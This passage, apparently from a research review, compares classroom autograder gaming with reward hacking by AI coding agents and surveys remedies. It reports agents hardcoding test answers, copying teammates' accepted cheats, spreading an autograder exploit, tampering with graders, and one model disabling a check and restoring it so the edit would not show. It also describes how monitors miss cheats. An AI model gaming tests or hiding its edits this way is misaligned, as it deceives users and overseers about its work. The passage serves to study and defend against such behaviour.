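These figures overstate the effect of the teammate's example. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Records were also more likely to contain a cheat for problems on which agents tended to cheat anyway.

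In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many cheats the record contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even by this fairer comparison, the effect on Luna is much larger than the effect in Rauhut's experiment. One accepted cheat multiplied Luna's odds of cheating by about 30, whereas learning how much the others lied roughly doubled the odds of lying among people who had underestimated it.

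The two experiments differ in an important way, however. Everybody knows how to misreport a die, whereas a programming cheat takes some work, and the record showed agents code that passed. The record may therefore have spread a method as well as a norm. Vaid found evidence for both explanations:

- When single agents saw a working cheat without any indication of who wrote it, the number who cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. This suggests that the method helps, but not enough to explain the much larger effect in teams.
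- Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. The code and the method were unchanged, so approval must matter too.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

A note saying that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's rate from 86 to 44 per cent. Without it, some agents may have taken the accepted code as a sign that the user wanted the odd test result. Luna's rate fell only from 95 to 81 per cent, so this innocent explanation accounts for few of its cases.

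Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mainly within the same conversation and left no lasting habit. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent continued from the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

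Cheats can spread without anyone following a norm. GenProg swaps edits between its best-scoring patches, so an edit that exploits a weak test can spread through its whole set of candidates. Cheats can spread in a similar way through a team of agents that shares accepted work. But selection doesn't explain why agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, since GenProg tends to discard rejected patches.

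A few agents can do a lot of damage. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an unplanned case in which Google DeepMind agents were working on 71 maths problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the autograder. The exploit spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to "solve" the remaining 34. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily and another 5 per cent did so after hesitating, while 24 per cent refused and raised the alarm. A much smaller share of agents cheated than in Vaid's teams, but one false solution may be enough to mark a problem as solved for everyone.

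Models given the same incentives also behaved differently. In all 84 of Vaid's trials where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and never cheated. The OpenAI models that usually cheated had the same rules, record and problems, so the difference must come from the models themselves, including how their developers trained them. The result may not apply to other Claude models or tasks, because Hu and colleagues had found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5.

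## Which remedies from classrooms and program repair work on coding agents?

Teachers have to work with the students they get, so their remedies against gaming mostly change the incentives. Developers of coding agents can use those remedies and can also change the model.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised tests | Which inputs the author can know in advance | Hardcoding | Calling the reference solution |
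| Held-out tests | Which tests the author can see | Hardcoding, much narrow code | Copied answers |
| A separate grader | What the author can call or change | Tampering, redirection | Hardcoding, narrow code |
| Banned constructs | Which code can earn marks | Known tricks | New tricks |
| A charge for failed attempts | The cost of failing | Trial and error | Cheating on the first attempt |
| Review | The chance of detection | Tricks the reviewer recognises | Convincing mistakes |
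| Instructions | What the author knows is forbidden | Shortcuts that seemed allowed | Deliberate cheating |

### Random inputs against a table of answers

Kratzke recommends giving a substantial share of the marks for randomised tests. For example, the grader for countChar, the exercise on counting a character in a text, could generate ten new texts on each run. Each text would have ten characters picked at random from a, A, b and B.

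```java
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    String text = randomText("aAbB", 10);
    check(Submission.countChar('a', text) == Solution.countChar('a', text));
}
```

A submission that stores the answers to the four published examples has no entry for a text like "abBAaabAbB", so it has to return a default. The best default is 5, which is correct in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about a quarter of the time. Its chance of passing all ten tests is less than one in a million.

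A submission that calls `Solution.countChar` passes every time, because each check compares the reference solution with itself. Randomisation creates this opportunity, because the grader needs a reference solution to compute the answers to new inputs. Kratzke considered storing fixed answers instead, but that would limit the use of random tests.

The choice of random inputs matters too. If each text had five letters from the whole alphabet and the grader asked about a random letter, the correct answer would be 0 in 82 per cent of cases, so a program that always returned 0 would pass most of the tests. Kratzke therefore suggests generating inputs from patterns that target likely mistakes.

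Property-based tests need no reference solution, because they check a rule that every correct answer must follow. For example, the count for two joined texts must equal the sum of their separate counts. But a program that always returns 0 also follows this rule, much as GenProg passed a check for out-of-order numbers with an empty list.

Random tests also repeat the same inputs if the generator always starts from the same number, called a seed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a coding agent's patch that checked for the test's seeds and returned answers from a table. The patch passed and was among the examples used to train another model. A new seed for each run would have defeated it. It is not known how much randomisation alone reduces gaming by agents, because Thaman introduced it together with several other protections.

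### Who writes the held-out tests?

Hiding tests makes gaming harder, but it removes information that honest students and agents could use. Somebody also has to write the held-out tests and get their expected results right.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by writing patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8 per cent over three runs, so the same tests gave much less protection against a stronger model. Both models saw part of the developers' fix, which an agent normally wouldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 per cent.

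Sonnet 4 then wrote new tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) failed on the developers' fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Training with tests like these would penalise correct programs.

A useful test must also fail on the wrong patch. A language model judged whether the new tests did this, and Rajan checked its positive verdicts by running the programs. Of the 61 verdicts that could be checked, 31 were right. In one version of the experiment, the model classified seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

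The 61.9 per cent figure comes from tests for 11 tasks in two projects, and Sonnet 4 is an old model. Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a training set, counting a test only if the correct program passed it and the wrong one failed. This is a strong argument for checking tests by running them. But this check requires a correct program for comparison, and a programmer who has just asked an agent to write that program doesn't have one yet.

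### Keeping the grader out of reach

Running the grader as a separate process closes the gap that random tests leave. The submission receives each input as text and prints its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the reference solution's. A call to `Solution.countChar` fails because that method doesn't exist in the submission's process, and a submission that quits early doesn't stop the grader.

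Kratzke knew of no unit testing framework that worked this way in 2019, and used stopgaps instead. One blocked the command that ends a Java program. Another made sure that the real grade came after any false one, because VPL reads only the last grade in the output.

Newer benchmarks for agents often keep the grader separate. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark where agents repeatedly extend their own code, grades a copy of the agent's files in a separate container (an isolated environment for running software). Most of its graders also repeat checks from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass if it breaks something that used to work.

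In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) also recorded every command in a log the agent could not reach. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible check in a test file, ran the tests and immediately restored the check. The final files looked untouched, so the edit showed up only in the log.

Isolation takes away nothing that honest authors need, but it doesn't prevent hardcoding. In Ghosh's main experiment, which used ImpossibleBench's altered contest problems, all 55 cheats involved fitting the solution to the incorrect test.

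*The Verification Horizon* shows which shortcuts were still associated with success after the Qwen Team had removed later project history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. The figures come from training runs of a Qwen model, and one run can include several behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
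| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving solution files | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs with tampering passed less often than average, possibly because isolation had made tampering ineffective. However, agents may tamper mainly when they can't solve a task, and that would lower the pass rate too. Retrieving a solution was still associated with success, because an agent that finds a correct patch doesn't need to tamper with the grader.

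### Searching the code for known tricks

Kratzke's grader also searched submissions for calls to the reference solution and for Java features that could disguise one. For exercises on recursion, it could look for loops. These checks work well when an exercise is small and the teacher knows exactly which construct to ban.

Program repair offers a warning about bans. GenProg couldn't write new constants and therefore rarely hardcoded anything, but it deleted features instead.

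Fixed rules have had limited success with agents. Ghosh's rules checked for signs such as changed test files, attempts to use the network and test values copied into the solution. They caught 27 of the 55 cheats. They missed programs that returned 0 whenever an input was 0, for example, because such a simple condition doesn't look like a copied test. An early version flagged a variable called `nc` because a networking tool has the same name.

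### Charging for failure or for cheating

After British Columbia introduced the regression penalty, students made about half as many submissions and reported doing more of their own testing. The penalty was for failure rather than cheating, and penalizing one can have the opposite effect on gaming from penalizing the other.

Let a pass be worth 1, p the probability that honest work passes and F the cost of failing. Let q be the probability that someone detects a cheat, and D the penalty for being caught. If undetected cheats always pass and detected ones earn nothing, the expected values are

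honest work: p − (1 − p)F

cheating: (1 − q) − qD.

Raising F lowers only the value of honest work, so it makes cheating relatively more attractive. It can still help if it leads people to check their work and so raises p, as it seems to have done in Canada. Raising D or q makes cheating less attractive. If p is 0.3, F is 0 and only one cheat in ten is detected, the penalty for detected cheating must exceed six times the value of a pass to make honest work the better choice. If half are detected, the penalty only has to exceed 0.4 times the value of a pass.

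Agents don't follow this calculation closely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play three puzzle games where they could cheat by reading a hidden answer file or exploiting a planted bug. Threatening to punish or replace a model if it lost had little effect on cheating, and the Claude and Gemini models even cheated less. The threats were only text in the prompt, and nothing happened to models that lost.

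Many of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's study would have happened even with a limit on attempts. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs did not distinguish agents that went on to cheat from those that didn't. Kratzke saw hardcoding as a novice's last resort, but these agents often started with it, perhaps because they could read the impossible test from the beginning.

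### What reviewers catch

A human reviewer can notice tricks that nobody has written a rule for. But people don't reliably catch errors in code that passes its tests, as happened when programmers submitted wrong patches from repair tools. They are also too slow to check every attempt in training.

Language models are faster, but their accuracy depends on the task. A language model caught all 55 of Ghosh's cheats and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest runs. The short programs probably helped, because a special case is easy to see in them. Gabor and colleagues report in *EvilGenie* that GPT-5 missed 16.7 per cent of cases across all problems, with 1 per cent false alarms. They cite the same miss rate from METR, with 4.6 per cent false alarms, on tasks that may have been more complex. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested on SWE-bench in 2025 did worse still.

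Ghosh also found a much simpler method, which is to ask the agents for a final report on what they changed and anything the user should know. When asked, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 cheats, but they mostly wrote nothing to the user, so their silence is weak evidence that they meant to hide it. Asking takes almost no effort, though a model with something to gain from a favourable report might disclose less.

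*The Verification Horizon* argues that no single method of checking is easy to scale, complete and hard to fool. Tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model reviewers cover more, but a model trained against them can learn what they rate highly. Experts are thorough and hard to fool, but they can't review enough work.

The Qwen Team saw the weakness of model reviewers when training a model to build web pages. One reviewer scored the code and screenshots, and the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. When another reviewer tested the pages by clicking and typing in a browser, the length of the code stayed stable, because extra code didn't raise the score unless it changed how the page worked.

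### Telling the agent not to cheat

In June 2025, METR published the results of adding different sentences to a prompt. Rogero reproduces them.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the designer of the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because Stanford researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

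The table alone can't establish that instructions backfire, though people sometimes cite the 95 per cent as evidence that they can. Rogero's version doesn't give the task, the model or the number of runs. The figures are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 runs per prompt. In that case, the rise from 80 to 95 per cent would be three runs and could easily be chance. The table shows much more clearly that none of the requests came close to eliminating the behaviour.

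A one-week project from December 2025, published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, repeated part of METR's work with OpenAI's o3. The task was to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained model almost identical to a reference copy. An agent could cheat by copying the reference. A GPT-5 judge found cheating in all ten runs with the original prompt. Telling the agent that it couldn't just copy the reference and had to train its own model didn't help. Adding "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced the number of runs with cheating to three out of ten.

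The fall from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one task and one judge. BlueDot's account suggests the warning worked because o3 treated the task as a competition with enforced rules. If so, the warning informed o3 about its situation, and a different setting might need different wording.

Ghosh's results are more recent and more encouraging. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 altered contest problems with one of four sentences added to its instructions.

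| Added sentence | Problems with a cheat, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

On ordinary problems, Sonnet 5.5 passed 28 or 29 out of 30 with each of the last three sentences, compared with 29 without any. This rules out a large loss of honest work, but not a small one.

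The sentence that worked best doesn't mention an observer, so fear of detection can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Ghosh told the agent that the session was recorded but gave it an extra tool that was supposedly private. The agent cheated on four problems, compared with six without the tool, and never used the tool to write the cheat. The notices may simply have reminded the agent that special-casing was wrong.

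But naming the forbidden trick didn't work on o3 in BlueDot's test. Roth and colleagues found that explicit bans reduced cheating in all five of their models without eliminating it. Instructions are worth adding because they take little effort, but their effect depends on the model and the task, so they can't be relied on to protect a grader.

### When the penalty changes the model

Penalizing a model during training works differently from penalizing a student. A penalty deters students only if they know about it and expect to be caught. A training penalty works without warning, because losing reward makes the model less likely to try similar shortcuts later, even on tasks where no penalty applies.

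The Qwen Team tried this with a monitor that read everything an agent did and reduced the reward for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor flagged the run | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

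The total fell by nearly eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. The rise in unflagged passes suggests that the model learned to solve more tasks itself. But the team used the same monitor to penalise cheating and to measure it, so any trick it missed would count as honest work. The team kept looking for new tricks during training and updated the monitor, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so an independent audit would be better evidence.

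Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its reasoning while continuing to cheat, as Rogero notes. Students can learn to hide their cheating too, but they have to work out what gives it away, whereas training can favour whatever escapes detection even if the model has no information that a monitor exists.

For these reasons, developers tend to combine remedies. *MiMo-V2.6* describes adding examples of good behaviour before reinforcement learning, removing leaked solutions, searching for exploits in advance and auditing runs throughout training. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed set of checks will keep working as models improve. Rajan's results support this, since the stronger of two attackers defeated far more of the same tests.

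Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation prompting on two Qwen models, training them with a sentence that encouraged the exploit. The models used the exploit nearly 100 per cent of the time with the sentence and almost never after it was removed. This remedy has no obvious classroom equivalent, since a teacher who allowed cheating all semester would hardly expect honest work in the exam.
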